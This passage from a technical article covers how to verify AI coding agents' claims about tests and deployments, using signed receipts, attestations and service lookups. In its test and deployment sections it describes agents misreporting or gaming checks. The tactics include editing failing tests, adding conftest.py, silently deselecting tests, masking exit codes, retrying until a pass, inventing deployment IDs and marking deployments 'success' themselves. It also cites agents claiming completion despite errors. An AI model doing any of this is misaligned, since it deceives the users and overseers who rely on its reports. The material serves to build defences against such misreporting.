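| Same protocol under both sets of rules | Pass | Pass |
| Complete accounting | Pass | Inconclusive |
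| Permission to report descriptive results | Granted | Blocked |

"Inconclusive" is the right verdict here, because either a crash or a concealed result could explain a missing receipt. The trial demonstrates the mechanism on only one omission, which the researchers chose, so it does not provide a detection rate.

### What the records must contain

Even with full coverage, the 30 receipts might omit a fact needed to check a claim. The recorded fields must also pass Zhu and Chang's sufficiency test, which requires that if two executions leave the same record, the claim is either true of both or false of both.

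One of their claims concerns the buyer's surplus, which is the value of the purchase to the buyer minus both the price and the value of the buyer's best alternative. Suppose a room costs 100 and the best alternative is worth nothing. A buyer who values the room at 150 has a surplus of 50, and one who values it at 110 has a surplus of 10. If both write the same messages, their transcripts are identical, so the transcript alone isn't enough to determine the surplus. Adding the buyer's private valuation to the record removes the ambiguity.

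Whether a record is sufficient depends on what could have happened, not on how a verifier behaves. A verifier that always returns "inconclusive" never makes a mistake, but this does not make an empty record sufficient.

Zhu and Chang applied the test to 12 types of claim. Eight concern single transactions, such as the seller's profit, and four concern the whole experiment, such as whether its results were stable.

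| Recorded evidence | Claim types it determines |
|---|---|
| Final figures | 0 of 12 |
| Transcript and final figures | 0 of 12 |
| Generic signed receipt | 0 of 12 |
| ClaimReceipt's transaction receipt, with its private data opened | 6 of 12 |
| Full ClaimReceipt schema | 12 of 12 |

The last row is true by construction, because the researchers chose the schema's fields to determine these 12 types. They don't say the fields can determine other types, such as an agent's intent. The zero for generic receipts also depends on which types are on the list. If the runtime is honest, an ordinary receipt with an exit code is enough to support the claim "the command in call 12 ended with exit code 0".

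More direct support for the schema's design comes from a test in which the researchers removed each of its 13 groups of fields in turn. Every removal left at least one claim undetermined. When they withheld all private data from the verifier, coverage and the protocol check still passed, but all eight transaction claims became inconclusive. They had predicted this result and recorded the prediction before the test.

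### Costs and limits of ClaimReceipt

ClaimReceipt adds little overhead. Writing the ticket and the receipt took 428 microseconds per transaction, or 0.021% of the time the models needed. The records took up 9.9 KB per transaction, and an auditor with access to the private data could verify each transaction's records in 734 microseconds. The greater drawback is reduced confidentiality, because an auditor can check the buyer's surplus only by seeing the private valuation that the simulation hides from the seller.

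The evidence for the system is narrow. The prospective trial used one simulated market and one small language model, Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B, with a single repetition. The verifier gave the expected verdict on 11 deliberate faults and did not flag any of eight harmless variations, but the researchers designed all of these cases themselves. In an exploratory test, another language model read the specification and correctly predicted the verifier's verdicts on three of the 11 faults. The specification may have been unclear, or the model may have been too weak to interpret it.

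One operator also held the keys for all the local roles. The outside timestamp keeps that operator from backdating a new manifest, but not from writing a biased one or signing false receipts. Zhu and Chang's next step would be to give the roles to separate organisations, which they have not yet tested.

A company could apply the method to run B by registering each run with an outside log before the first tool call and requiring a closing record for every registered run, including failed and abandoned ones. If the operator registers five runs of the same task and shows one, the customer can ask for the other four. The customer could also issue the tickets itself and reject any result without one. But the operator could still rehearse the task in an unregistered runtime and register only the attempt it expects to succeed. ClaimReceipt has the same limit, and every passing verdict from its verifier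 carries a warning that it covers only registered transactions.

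## Test results

Rehearsing is especially easy with tests because an agent can run them many times and keep only the best report. A typical test report also contains little to distinguish one attempt from another. OpenTelemetry's *Test*, a group of standard field names for monitoring data, has fields for the names and outcomes of test cases and suites but none for the source code or the run. In that format, run A's report on c1 and run B's report on c2 could be identical.

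### What a test report has to identify

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties each verdict to the artefact version, the verifier version and the environment's identity. For "214 tests passed" to be evidence about run B, the record needs the following fields (the values are invented).

| Field | Value in run B | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source commit | c2, with no uncommitted changes | The tests ran on c1 |
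| Digest of the test files | 9a3e… | The agent weakened a test |
| Digest of the test configuration | 40d7… | A setting excludes a folder of tests |
| Command | `pytest tests/` | A filter selected only some tests |
| Exit code | 0 | The test program crashed after printing its results |
| Digest of the environment image | 6bc2… | The tests pass only with another version of a library |
| Test runner and version | pytest 9.0 | Another program wrote the report |
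| Run identifier and attempt | e83b…, attempt 1 | The report comes from another run, or follows failed attempts |

Git computes a commit's identifier by hashing its contents and history, so the identifier of c2 already covers any tests stored with the code. A separate digest is still useful because c2 contains the tests as the agent left them, and the verifier needs to compare them with the tests the project's owner approved.

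An exit code means little without the command that produced it. `pytest tests/ | tail -n 1` prints only the last line of the results, and in most shells it returns the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even if tests failed. Run directly, pytest returns 1 if a test fails and 5 if it finds no tests. A program that only searches the output for the word "failed" would not detect that no tests were found.

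### Genuine reports that mislead

Some test programs, such as Go's test command, reuse earlier results. Go repeats an earlier success and marks it "(cached)" if the program and the files and environment variables it used have not changed. Suppose c2 changes only the payment code, and a similar cache reruns 30 tests and copies the other 184 results from run A. This saves time, and the copied results are usually correct, but they may be out of date if something the cache doesn't track has changed, such as the test database overnight. The runner should switch the cache off or mark each reused result with the run that produced it.

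A report can also become outdated after the tests. Developers often rebase a branch, reapplying its changes on top of the newest main code. Rebasing c2 creates a new commit, c3, which may fail even though c2 passed. Kainan and Hershman prefer to attach evidence to the commit that reaches the main branch, because rebasing and similar operations rewrite commits before then. Test reports should follow the same rule, so the runner has to test c3.

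An agent can make a failing test pass by editing the test. If a test expects a total of 90 and the code returns 100, the agent can change the expected value to 100, and the report will list the test as passed. The agent can also add a `conftest.py` file, which pytest loads automatically and which can change how pytest records outcomes. Such edits may be legitimate, for example when the task changes the price rules and therefore the correct total. A digest shows that the tests changed, but a person has to decide whether the change was appropriate.

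A report that all tests passed may cover only part of the test suite. Suppose a project has 260 tests, 46 of them with "payment" in their names. The command `pytest tests/ -k "not payment"` runs the other 214, and all of them pass. pytest prints that it deselected 46 tests, but an agent can leave this out of its summary. To notice the missing tests, the verifier needs a list of the expected tests from a source the agent can't edit.

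### Five tries at a flaky test

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Suppose c2 contains a timing error that can charge a customer twice, and the test for it passes 30% of the time. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.7. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, so the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.832, or about 83%.

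| Attempts | Chance of at least one pass | Chance that every attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% |

How strongly a pass supports c2 being correct depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks c2 is equally likely to be correct or to contain the timing error, and the test always passes if c2 is correct but passes 30% of the time if it has the error. A pass on the only attempt raises the probability that c2 is correct to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 77%. If the agent could try five times and show one pass, the probability rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.832) ≈ 55%. Five passes in five recorded attempts would raise it to 99.8%.

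The 83% chance of at least one pass assumes that the five attempts are independent. If the failures come from a slow machine and all five attempts use it, they will tend to fail together, and the chance will be lower.

Banning retries would be impractical. If each of 214 tests passes 99.9% of the time on correct code, all of them pass together only 0.999²¹⁴ ≈ 81% of the time, so almost one report in five would contain a false alarm. The runner can instead follow a retry rule set in advance, as ClaimReceipt sets the expected runs, and report every attempt. Jarmak advises choosing the measure for repeated trials by how failures would matter in deployment, which rules out "passed at least once" for a payment service.

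### A separate test runner

An agent's decision to submit its work is weak evidence that the work is correct. In a set of 1,750 attempts covering 50 tasks and four models, Jarmak reports that one model submitted work in 100% of its trials but that an external check counted only 44% as solved. A separate test runner provides such a check, and it also removes most of the opportunities for misleading reports. For run B, it would work as follows:

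1. The runtime sends the runner the full identifier of c2, the identifier of run B and the attempt number.
2. The runner downloads c2 from the repository, not from the agent's workspace. It starts a new environment from an image with a known digest and does not load any cached test results.
3. It deletes the test files and test configuration in c2 and restores protected versions, which the agent can't change. Overwriting files is not enough, because an added `conftest.py` would survive.
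4. It runs a fixed command, stores the full output, and compares the names of the tests with the expected list.
5. A process outside the test environment writes the record and signs it.

If the agent wrote new tests, the runner can run them afterwards and report them separately, so that restoring the protected files doesn't discard useful tests.

The signature should come from the runner's workload identity, which identifies a running program rather than a person. GitHub, which hosts code and runs automated jobs on it, uses such identities so that developers do not have to manage signing keys. In GitHub's ready-made signing step, *actions/attest* (2024), the job obtains an identity token and uses it to request a short-lived signing certificate from Sigstore, an open-source signing project. There is therefore no long-lived key for the agent to steal.

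But the runner executes code that the agent wrote. If the tests run in the same job as the signing step, code in c2 may be able to request a certificate and sign its own report. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for secure builds, addresses this danger at its highest build level by requiring the platform to keep signing secrets away from user-defined steps and to prevent runs from influencing one another. For tests, this means running the tests and signing the report in separate jobs, so that only the signing job can request a certificate.

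Separating the jobs does not stop the tested code from falsifying the results. pytest normally runs that code in the same process as the tests, so code in c2 could call `os._exit(0)`, which ends the process immediately with exit code 0. The runner can catch this because the results for the remaining tests are missing. Code that also writes a false results file is harder to catch. It is safer to run the service in one container and test it over the network from another, so that the code in c2 can affect only its own responses. Even then, the tests may be too weak to find the bug. Jarmak distinguishes between whether a verifier ran reliably on the intended artefact and whether it can tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and a signature can help only with the first.

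### What in-toto, SLSA and GitHub attest

The runner could invent its own format for the signed record, but existing formats already have tools for reading and verifying them. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a general one. A statement identifies a subject by its digest and makes a claim about it, called the predicate. A further field gives the predicate's type, so that a program knows how to read it. For run B, a statement with in-toto's test-result predicate could look like this, with shortened type names and digests:

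```
{
  "_type": "…/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{"digest": {"gitCommit": "c2…"}}],
  "predicateType": "…/test-result/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      {"name": "tests", "digest": {"sha256": "9a3e…"}},
      {"name": "image", "digest": {"sha256": "6bc2…"}}
    ],
    "passedTests": ["test_login", "test_refund", "…"],
    "warnedTests": [],
    "failedTests": []
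  }
}
```

The list of passed tests makes it easy to detect a subset. The predicate can also hold a web address, but in-toto's published code defines no field for the command, the exit code or the run. A developer can add a `run` field, and a signature over the whole statement will cover it. But under in-toto's rules, programs ignore fields they do not recognise, so a standard verifier would accept run A's statement for run B if both tested the same commit. The verifier for run B must therefore check the added field.

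The in-toto statement is only a format, and neither it nor the envelope that holds its signature shows that a test program ran. Carabiner Systems' *beaker* links the statement to a test run by running a project's tests itself and writing the results into the statement's predicate. Its developers call it experimental, and so far it runs only Go tests. The in-toto project describes its whole attestation framework as still under development.

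SLSA's provenance format is another in-toto predicate, and it describes how software was built. For an image built from c2, it can record the repository, the commit, the build platform and, optionally, an identifier for the build and its start and end times. It has no field for test results, so an image can have valid provenance even if its tests failed or never ran. The list of dependencies is complete only on a best-effort basis, and the provenance does not directly record traffic with build caches. A reader also has to trust the build platform, which SLSA defines to include the hardware and the people who run the service.

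SLSA has four build levels. Level 0 has no requirements, and level 1 requires provenance but not a signature, so the provenance is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the provenance, and level 3 adds the isolation described above. In SLSA, level 0 is meant for development and test builds that run on the machine where they were built, such as unit tests. That makes sense for a developer who watches the tests run, but not for a user who has only an agent's report.

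GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, a current service based on these formats, signs a record of the workflow (the file of instructions for an automated job), the repository, the commit, the environment and the event that started the job. By itself, the service meets SLSA level 2. An organisation can reach level 3 by putting the build in a reusable workflow, which is separate from the project that calls it. The service also writes attestations to a public log for public repositories, but not private ones.

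GitHub's signing step produces build provenance by default, but it also has a custom mode that signs any predicate the workflow supplies. A workflow could use this mode to sign a genuine test result, or to sign `{"result": "PASSED"}` without running a test. The signature identifies the workflow but doesn't show whether a test ran, so a verifier must also inspect the workflow's instructions. If run B's agent can edit those instructions, it can decide what GitHub signs. A reusable workflow in a repository that the agent cannot change prevents this.

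GitHub advises against signing frequent builds that exist only for automated testing, and points out that an attestation has no security benefit unless somebody verifies it. This advice is sensible for the dozens of test runs an agent may start while it works, but not for the run that supports the final claim, because a user or a program will check that run. The separate runner can sign that one record and include in it the number of earlier attempts.

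### Agentic Process Evidence

Neither a test result nor build provenance leads from c2 back to what the agent did. Kainan and Hershman's Agentic Process Evidence is meant to fill this gap. It links a commit to the logs of every agent session that affected it, in four stages:

1. A collector records each session, either through hooks (points where the harness reports an event) or from the harness's own transcript, or with a proxy. The logs and the signing key are out of the agent's reach.
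2. When somebody makes the commit, the collector's software signs an in-toto statement whose subject is the commit. The statement lists the location and SHA-256 digest of every session log.
3. A registry stores the statement and the logs, and can find the statement for a given commit.
4. Before a merge or deployment, a gate checks the signature, the signer, the commit and the log digests, and then applies the organisation's policies. If the statement is missing, the gate blocks the change.

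Starting from c2, an auditor could use this statement to find run B's log and, inside it, the call that ran the tests. The statement has no field for test outcomes. Its `result` field contains a value such as "COMPLETED", which describes how the whole process ended and could appear even if three tests failed. The table compares the statement with in-toto's test-result predicate and SLSA's provenance.

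| Information | Test-result predicate | SLSA provenance | Agentic Process Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source commit | As the subject | Among the dependencies | As the subject |
| Digests of tests and configuration | In `configuration` | No separate field | No separate field |
| Test command and exit code | No field | No field | Only in the session log, if the harness recorded them |
| Environment image | In `configuration` | Among the dependencies, best effort | No field |
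| Run | No field | Optional build identifier | Through the session logs |
| Test outcomes | Yes | No | Only in the session log |

Like other signed records, these may be wrong because the collector may have missed a session or recorded a false event. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells registry software of the kind their design needs. Their paper describes the components but reports no results from operating them, so there is no evidence yet of how often the collector misses a session or how much overhead the gate adds. The logs in the paper are illustrations. In one, the digest of a newly written source file begins with e3b0c442, as the digest of an empty file does.

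The paper warns that GitHub accepts a status of "skipped" or "neutral" even when a project requires the check to succeed before a merge. A check used as such a gate must therefore fail explicitly if the evidence is missing. A required test job has the same weakness, since an agent that can cause the job to be skipped does not need to pass the tests.

### A signed report or an independent rerun

Checking the signature on a test report takes less than a millisecond. Rerunning the tests takes as long as the suite does, for example eight minutes, and requires the source code, the environment image and any test databases. Rerunning them means the verifier no longer has to trust the original runner. This helps a customer who suspects the operator, because the operator may control both the agent and the runner.

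A rerun and a signed report also support different claims. A rerun is evidence that c2 passes its tests, but not that run B tested c2. If the agent invented its test report and c2 happens to be correct, the rerun succeeds without exposing this. A signed report from run B's runner can support both claims, as long as the runner is trustworthy.

SLSA describes a similar option for builds, in which two or more independent platforms build the same source and compare the results. It does not require this, partly because some builds are hard to reproduce exactly and partly because owners of closed-source software would have to share their code with outsiders or maintain several independent platforms themselves. SLSA also warns that platforms running the same software may share a vulnerability, so an attacker could compromise all of them. Rerunning tests is less demanding because only the outcomes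 have to match, not every byte. But two runners that load the same faulty `conftest.py` will produce the same wrong result.

A failed rerun does not prove that the original report was false. If run B's report accurately records a pass of the test that succeeds 30% of the time, a single rerun will still fail 70% of the time. Repeated reruns help with tests this unreliable, because such a test has only a 0.24% chance of passing five times in a row. They are much less useful for mild flakiness, since a test that passes 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five.

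For most changes, the separate runner is a good compromise. It repeats the agent's own tests in a clean environment, and everyone who later relies on the result can check its signature with almost no effort. Another rerun by the customer is worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences or when the customer has no reason to trust the runner's operator.

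## Deployment IDs and confirmation from the service

A customer can check run B's tests by having them repeated, but repeating the deployment would change staging again. The agent supports this half of its report with the identifier dep-318. The identifier points to a record that the deployment service keeps but, unlike a log or a test report, contains no information about the event. A model can write "dep-318" without deploying anything, and if it has seen dep-316 and dep-317 in earlier output, it can guess the next number correctly. The identifier becomes evidence only when someone other than the agent looks up the record.

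### Looking up dep-318

The verifier, a program that the agent can't access, should send the query itself. It should take the service's address from its own configuration, because an address supplied by the agent could lead to a page the agent wrote. It also needs its own credentials, and these should be read-only so that a faulty or compromised verifier can't change staging.

Suppose dep-318 is deployment 318 in a GitHub repository. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deployments*, a token with read permission for deployments is enough for the lookup. The response for run B could look like this, with invented values and most fields left out:

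```
{
  "id": 318,
  "sha": "c2…",
  "ref": "fix-payment",
  "environment": "staging",
  "creator": {"login": "deploy-bot"},
  "created_at": "2026-10-07T10:21:08Z",
  "payload": {"run": "e83b…"}
}
```

Amazon's Elastic Container Service (ECS), which runs programs packaged as containers, offers a similar lookup. Its *DescribeServiceRevisions* operation retrieves a service revision, which groups the settings of a deployed version. The table compares what the verifier can check in the two systems.

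| Check | GitHub | Amazon ECS | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Lookup by number | Lookup by full resource name | The agent invented the identifier |
| Creator | `creator` | No field in the service revision | A person or another system deployed |
| Environment | `environment` | Cluster and service | The deployment went elsewhere |
| Version | Commit, in `sha` | `imageDigest` for each container | The deployment used c1 |
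| Time | `created_at` | `startedAt` of the deployment | The deployment belongs to run A |
| Final status | Latest deployment status | `status` | The deployment failed or hasn't finished |
| Version running now | Not recorded | Running copies of each revision | Someone replaced or rolled back c2 |

The verifier should compare the commit in `sha`, not the branch name in `ref`, because the branch may later point to another commit. It should also compare the environment with the separate `original_environment` field. In GitHub's sample response, the original environment is staging and the current one is production.

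GitHub can return a success code for a deployment request without creating a deployment. If run B's branch lacks the newest changes from the main branch, GitHub can merge those changes into it instead of deploying. It then returns code 202, which programs usually treat as success, so an agent could report a deployment that doesn't exist. If the agent then repeats the request, it deploys a merge commit that the tests never ran on.

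ECS identifies a container image by its digest, not its commit, so the verifier needs something that links the two, such as build provenance. People often refer to images by tags such as `latest`, which can move to a different image. According to AWS, ECS resolves the tag to a digest and uses that digest to start the service's other containers. However, the digest field is optional, and AWS's sample response for a service revision omits it. If the digest is missing, the version check is inconclusive.

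### Tying the deployment to run B

Neither system has a standard field for an agent's run. The creation time rules out run A's deployment, which happened yesterday. But a colleague or a parallel run could have deployed c2 while run B was open, and if all runs use the `deploy-bot` account, the creator does not show which run made the deployment.

The runtime's signed receipt for the deployment call provides a better link. Suppose call 14 began at 10:21:07, ended at 10:21:09 and returned the number 318. If the runtime's clock and the service's clock differ by at most 5 seconds, the creation time must satisfy

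10:21:02 ≤ `created_at` ≤ 10:21:14.

The two records then agree on the identifier and the time. One comes from the runtime and the other from the service, so the agent would have to falsify both.

GitHub's `payload` field can hold extra information, such as run B's identifier. The runtime has to fill in the field and keep the deployment credentials away from the agent. Otherwise the agent could create a new deployment of c1 with run B's identifier. If each run has separate credentials, the service's records could also show which run made the request, provided they include the credential or the account behind it.

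### A status that somebody else can write

A GitHub deployment is a request to deploy, and GitHub never accesses the servers. Another system receives the request, deploys the code and reports a status such as "pending", "failure" or "success". According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deployment statuses*, anyone with push access to the repository can create such a status. Coding agents often have push access so that they can submit their changes. Run B's agent could therefore create deployment 318 and mark it "success" without deploying anything to staging.

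The lookup would then return a genuine record with a false status. To catch this, the verifier must check who created the status as well as who created the deployment. The status should come from an account that only the deployment system can use.

GitHub's newer records for built artefacts have the same weakness. In GitHub's sample request, the caller supplies the image's digest, the environment and the status "deployed". Reusing an identifier can also be unsafe because, according to GitHub's documentation for artefact metadata, repeated requests with the same deployment name, environments and cluster create only one record. If runs A and B both use the name `staging-web`, a lookup by this name can't distinguish their deployments, so the verifier must also compare the digest and the time, and preferably use a unique identifier instead of the name.

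### Delayed results and rollbacks

A deployment can take minutes, so the agent may write its report before the service has a result. AWS's *API ServiceDeployment* lists nine status values for an ECS deployment. The table shows how a verifier could treat each one when checking the claim that c2 is on staging, assuming all earlier checks passed.

| ECS status | Verdict |
|---|---|
| `PENDING`, `IN_PROGRESS` | Inconclusive, ask again later |
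| `STOP_REQUESTED`, `ROLLBACK_REQUESTED`, `ROLLBACK_IN_PROGRESS` | Inconclusive, but c2 is probably on its way out |
| `SUCCESSFUL` | Pass, subject to a check of what runs now |
| `STOPPED`, `ROLLBACK_SUCCESSFUL` | Fail |
| `ROLLBACK_FAILED` | Fail, and somebody has to find out what staging serves |

A program that only searches for the word "SUCCESSFUL" could wrongly accept `ROLLBACK_SUCCESSFUL`, which means that ECS has gone back to an earlier version. The agent may not know about the rollback, because ECS can start one by itself when new containers fail to start or when an alarm reports a problem such as slow responses. AWS's *Amazon ECS introduces 1-click rollbacks for service deployments* (2025) explains that a person can also stop a deployment, and ECS then restores the earlier version automatically. AWS records when and why a rollback happened and which revision ECS restored, so a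 verifier can explain to the user why c2 is gone.

Even without a rollback, two versions can run side by side for a while. AWS's *describe_service_deployments* returns the number of running copies for both the old and the new revision. If staging should have four copies and it shows one of c2 and three of c1, most requests may still reach c1. The verifier should wait until four copies run c2 and none run c1.

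If a system only stores reports, as GitHub does, the verifier has to query the servers' platform to find out what is running. A version reported by the application is weaker evidence. Many services have a page that displays their version, but code in c2 produces that page, and the agent wrote some of this code, so the agent could make the page display any commit.

A correct status may also change later. When a new staging deployment succeeds, GitHub by default marks earlier successful ones in the same environment as "inactive". If run C deploys tomorrow, the current status of deployment 318 will no longer be "success", even though run B's report was true when the agent wrote it. The earlier statuses still show the success, but GitHub deletes them after 90 days. People with write access can also delete inactive deployments, and ECS deletes a service's deployment records together with the service.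 A failed lookup months later therefore does not show that the agent invented the identifier. The verifier should look up the deployment soon after the run and save the full response with the time.

### Timeouts and duplicate deployments

Sometimes the agent has no identifier because the deployment request timed out. The service may never have received the request, may have completed it and lost the response, or may still be working on it. Retrying is right in the first case but creates a second deployment in the other two.

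*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle this using LIMBO, a benchmark that simulates six services, including one for deployments, and injects faults such as timeouts. LIMBO keeps a hidden list of every action that took effect, so no model has to judge the outcome. Nine models and three commercial or open agent programs produced 25,930 test episodes.

When an action had taken effect but the response was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, since they usually looked for the result before trying again. When the request was still in progress, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. They looked, found nothing and tried again, and then the first request took effect too. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%. In another fault, the network delivered one request twice. The agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to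 look for a problem, and the six models' duplicate rate was 74%.

Li proves that looking first can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Let T be the longest time the agent takes to complete the task when the first request has failed for good, and λ the delay before a completed action becomes visible. Until the first request becomes visible, the agent sees the same thing whether that request is dead or merely slow. If it must finish within T in the first case, it will retry within T in the second case too. It therefore creates a duplicate whenever the request's delay δ satisfies

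δ > T + λ.

Suppose run B's agent sends the request at 10:21:00, finds no deployment at 10:21:40 and retries. The retry creates dep-318. At 10:22:30, the original request takes effect and creates dep-319. The agent reports dep-318, which passes the lookup, and has no record of dep-319. This may be harmless if both deploy c2. But if the agent fixed a bug after the timeout, the older request can put the faulty version back on staging. The verifier should therefore look up the deployment the agent named and also list all deployments to staging since the run started.

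Agents rarely warn the user about such duplicates. Of the 1,279 episodes in Li's main experiment with at least one duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%. In 80%, it also listed no uncertain actions, although the report form had a field for them.

Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a rule that waited 120 seconds before checking produced the right number of actions in 99% of episodes, compared with 43% for a 60-second wait. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait did so in 84%. None of LIMBO's simulated services documented a maximum, and Li writes that few real ones do. A verifier doesn't have to finish the task, so it can wait longer than the agent and check again the next day. But without a guaranteed maximum delay, or confirmation from the service that the request has ended, an empty result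 remains inconclusive.

### Idempotency keys

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique value that the client sends with a request. If the service has already accepted a request with this key, it returns the original result instead of acting again. The client can safely retry with the same key whether the first request failed, succeeded or is still in progress.

In a version of LIMBO where every action accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of episodes with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. However, 68% of the 56 retries where the first request had no key caused one, as did both retries where the agent changed the key, for example by adding `-retry1`.

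Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, state the condition for a safe retry as a formula. Let a be the proposed retry, o what the agent has observed, c the service's guarantees, and W(o, c) all situations compatible with both. The retry is justified if

ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c): Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w).

The first part means the retry uses a key that protects the original request. The second means the original request has ended and had no effect in every possible situation. A search that finds no deployment does not satisfy the second part. The table shows how many deployments each choice would leave in each of the three situations after a timeout.

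| Agent's choice | Original request failed | Still in progress | Completed but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A key prevents duplicates only while the service stores it, which is 24 hours in the contract that Liu and colleagues give the models. If run B pauses and resumes two days later, a retry with its old key could create a second deployment.

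Models can also choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid original key and a second, invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna used the valid one in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid one in only 10. The larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time, but the experiment covered only four kinds of task. Having the runtime attach the keys is safer, as Li also recommends.

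An idempotency key can also serve as evidence if the runtime forms it from the run identifier and the call number. All attempts of run B's call 14 would then share one key, which run A could not have used. If the service stored that key with the deployment and returned it in lookups, it would tie dep-318 to run B. The runtime has to leave the attempt number out of the key, because including it would give each retry a new key. GitHub's documentation lists no idempotency key for deployments. A runtime can put the value in `payload` and search for it after a timeout, which lets it recognise a duplicate but doesn't prevent one.

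### Completion that nobody can confirm

A deployment may have succeeded even though no available evidence can confirm it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between success and confirmation. Its simulated services hide what happened, and a program certifies a task as complete only if the goal is met in every situation compatible with the public evidence. The goal must also still be met after any requests in progress take effect, because a delayed action could undo it.

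In 37 simulated cases, four recovery methods each met the goal in 30 but certified only 28. In one of the two uncertified cases, the action took effect at a service that had no way to look it up. In the other, the action took effect after its permission had expired, so the result was present but unauthorised. The first case is frustrating for a user who asks only whether c2 is on staging, but "inconclusive" is still the right verdict because the same evidence would exist if the deployment had failed.

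Zhu and colleagues also tested two small language models on 29 cases each, while a program blocked unsafe actions. The models reached a certified completion in 9 of 58 attempts with the evidence alone, and in 30 of 58 when a planning program also recommended the next action. False claims of completion fell from 218 to 76, counting repeated claims within an attempt.

The result shows that such advice can help weak models, but not that a company needs an elaborate planner. In the 37 earlier cases, simple fixed rules certified as many completions as the planner and took 0.14 seconds of computing time in total, compared with 9.5 for the planner. All the methods received a list of the possible outcomes and delays, which real services seldom provide.

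### Receipts that the service signs

A lookup requires access to the service's records, and the answer may change or disappear. A receipt that the service signs at the time of the call would last longer. Sello, Figuera's proposed protocol for such receipts, also lets the agent's owner collect them without relying on the agent or its operator.

The agent identifies itself to services with an authorisation token, which proves that it may act for the owner. In Sello, the token also contains the owner's public encryption key and the addresses of the public logs that should receive the receipts. The issuer of the token signs all of this, so the agent can't substitute another key. When run B's agent asks the deployment service to deploy c2, the protocol works as follows:

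1. The service checks the signature on the token and carries out or refuses the request.
2. It writes a receipt with the type of action, SHA-256 digests of the request and the response, the result and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
4. It sends this to a public log, which returns a Merkle proof that the log contains it.

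The signed data includes the encrypted receipt and, in readable form, the token's SHA-256 digest. The owner computes the same digest and queries the logs for every entry that contains it. For each entry, the owner checks that it came from the log named in it, verifies the Merkle proof, finds the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt.

Sello uses the log's clock to handle stolen service keys. Once the registry lists a key as revoked, the owner rejects receipts that entered the log at or after the time of revocation. Backdating a forged receipt therefore doesn't help a thief, but forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

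A receipt's complete signed envelope takes up 467 bytes because it contains digests of the request and response instead of their text. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. Checking 100,000 receipts in a batch would take about 32 seconds of computing time. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these figures don't include the time to reach a real one. A service could answer the agent before sending the receipt to the log, so that the agent doesn't have to wait for the log.

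### What a Sello receipt would prove about dep-318

Sello's receipts have no field for a run. They identify the authorisation token, so they identify a run only if each run has its own token. If the company gives its agents one token for the whole week, run A's and run B's receipts have the same token digest. If each run gets a new token, the runtime can put the digest of run B's token in run B's manifest, and the verifier can reject receipts with any other digest. Run B's token must also stay within the run, because anyone who obtains it can make calls that produce receipts with the same digest.

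The owner also needs the original response to link the receipt to dep-318. The receipt contains only a digest of that response, so this works only if the runtime kept the text. Otherwise, the receipt shows that a call succeeded but not which deployment it created.

A receipt for the request doesn't show whether the deployment succeeded. The service may accept the request at 10:21 and sign a receipt with the result "success", but the new containers may crash at 10:24. The owner needs a later lookup or a second receipt to learn the final status. Sello would produce a second receipt if the runtime queried the status with run B's token, because that query is also a call to the service.

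A missing receipt for dep-318 only weakens the agent's own claim. But Sello's log can't support "run B deployed only to staging" any better than the runtime's log can, because an agent can use services that issue no receipts. Figuera suggests that selected services could send regular receipts during a run even if the agent doesn't call them, so a gap would be visible. He has not built this, and the operator could block those messages too.

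A service can also sign a false receipt. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services, since a real action often involves more than one. For dep-318, the image registry might confirm that someone downloaded the image of c2 at 10:21. But many companies run their own deployment service. A customer who distrusts such an operator gains little from the service's signature, because the operator also holds the service's signing key.

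### Log queries that return too little

An ordinary log search doesn't prove that its results are complete, so the owner of run B may receive ten valid receipts when the log contains twenty. Figuera describes three ways this can happen. The log's operator may leave entries out, the search index may not include them, or the owner may have searched the wrong log. The second is a practical problem for Sello, because its reference log, Sigstore's Rekor, may not support searches for the token's digest without additional software.

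He also gives three remedies:

- The log signs a statement that its answer contains every match up to a certain log size. If the answer later proves incomplete, the owner has evidence against the operator.
- The owner downloads the whole log and searches it. This prevents the operator from filtering the results but is expensive for a large public log.
- Services send each receipt to several independent logs, and the owner queries them all. A single dishonest log can then no longer hide a receipt.

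The first version of Sello includes none of these. If the company's own runtime is honest, it can detect missing receipts with less overhead, because it can count the calls run B made to services that issue them.

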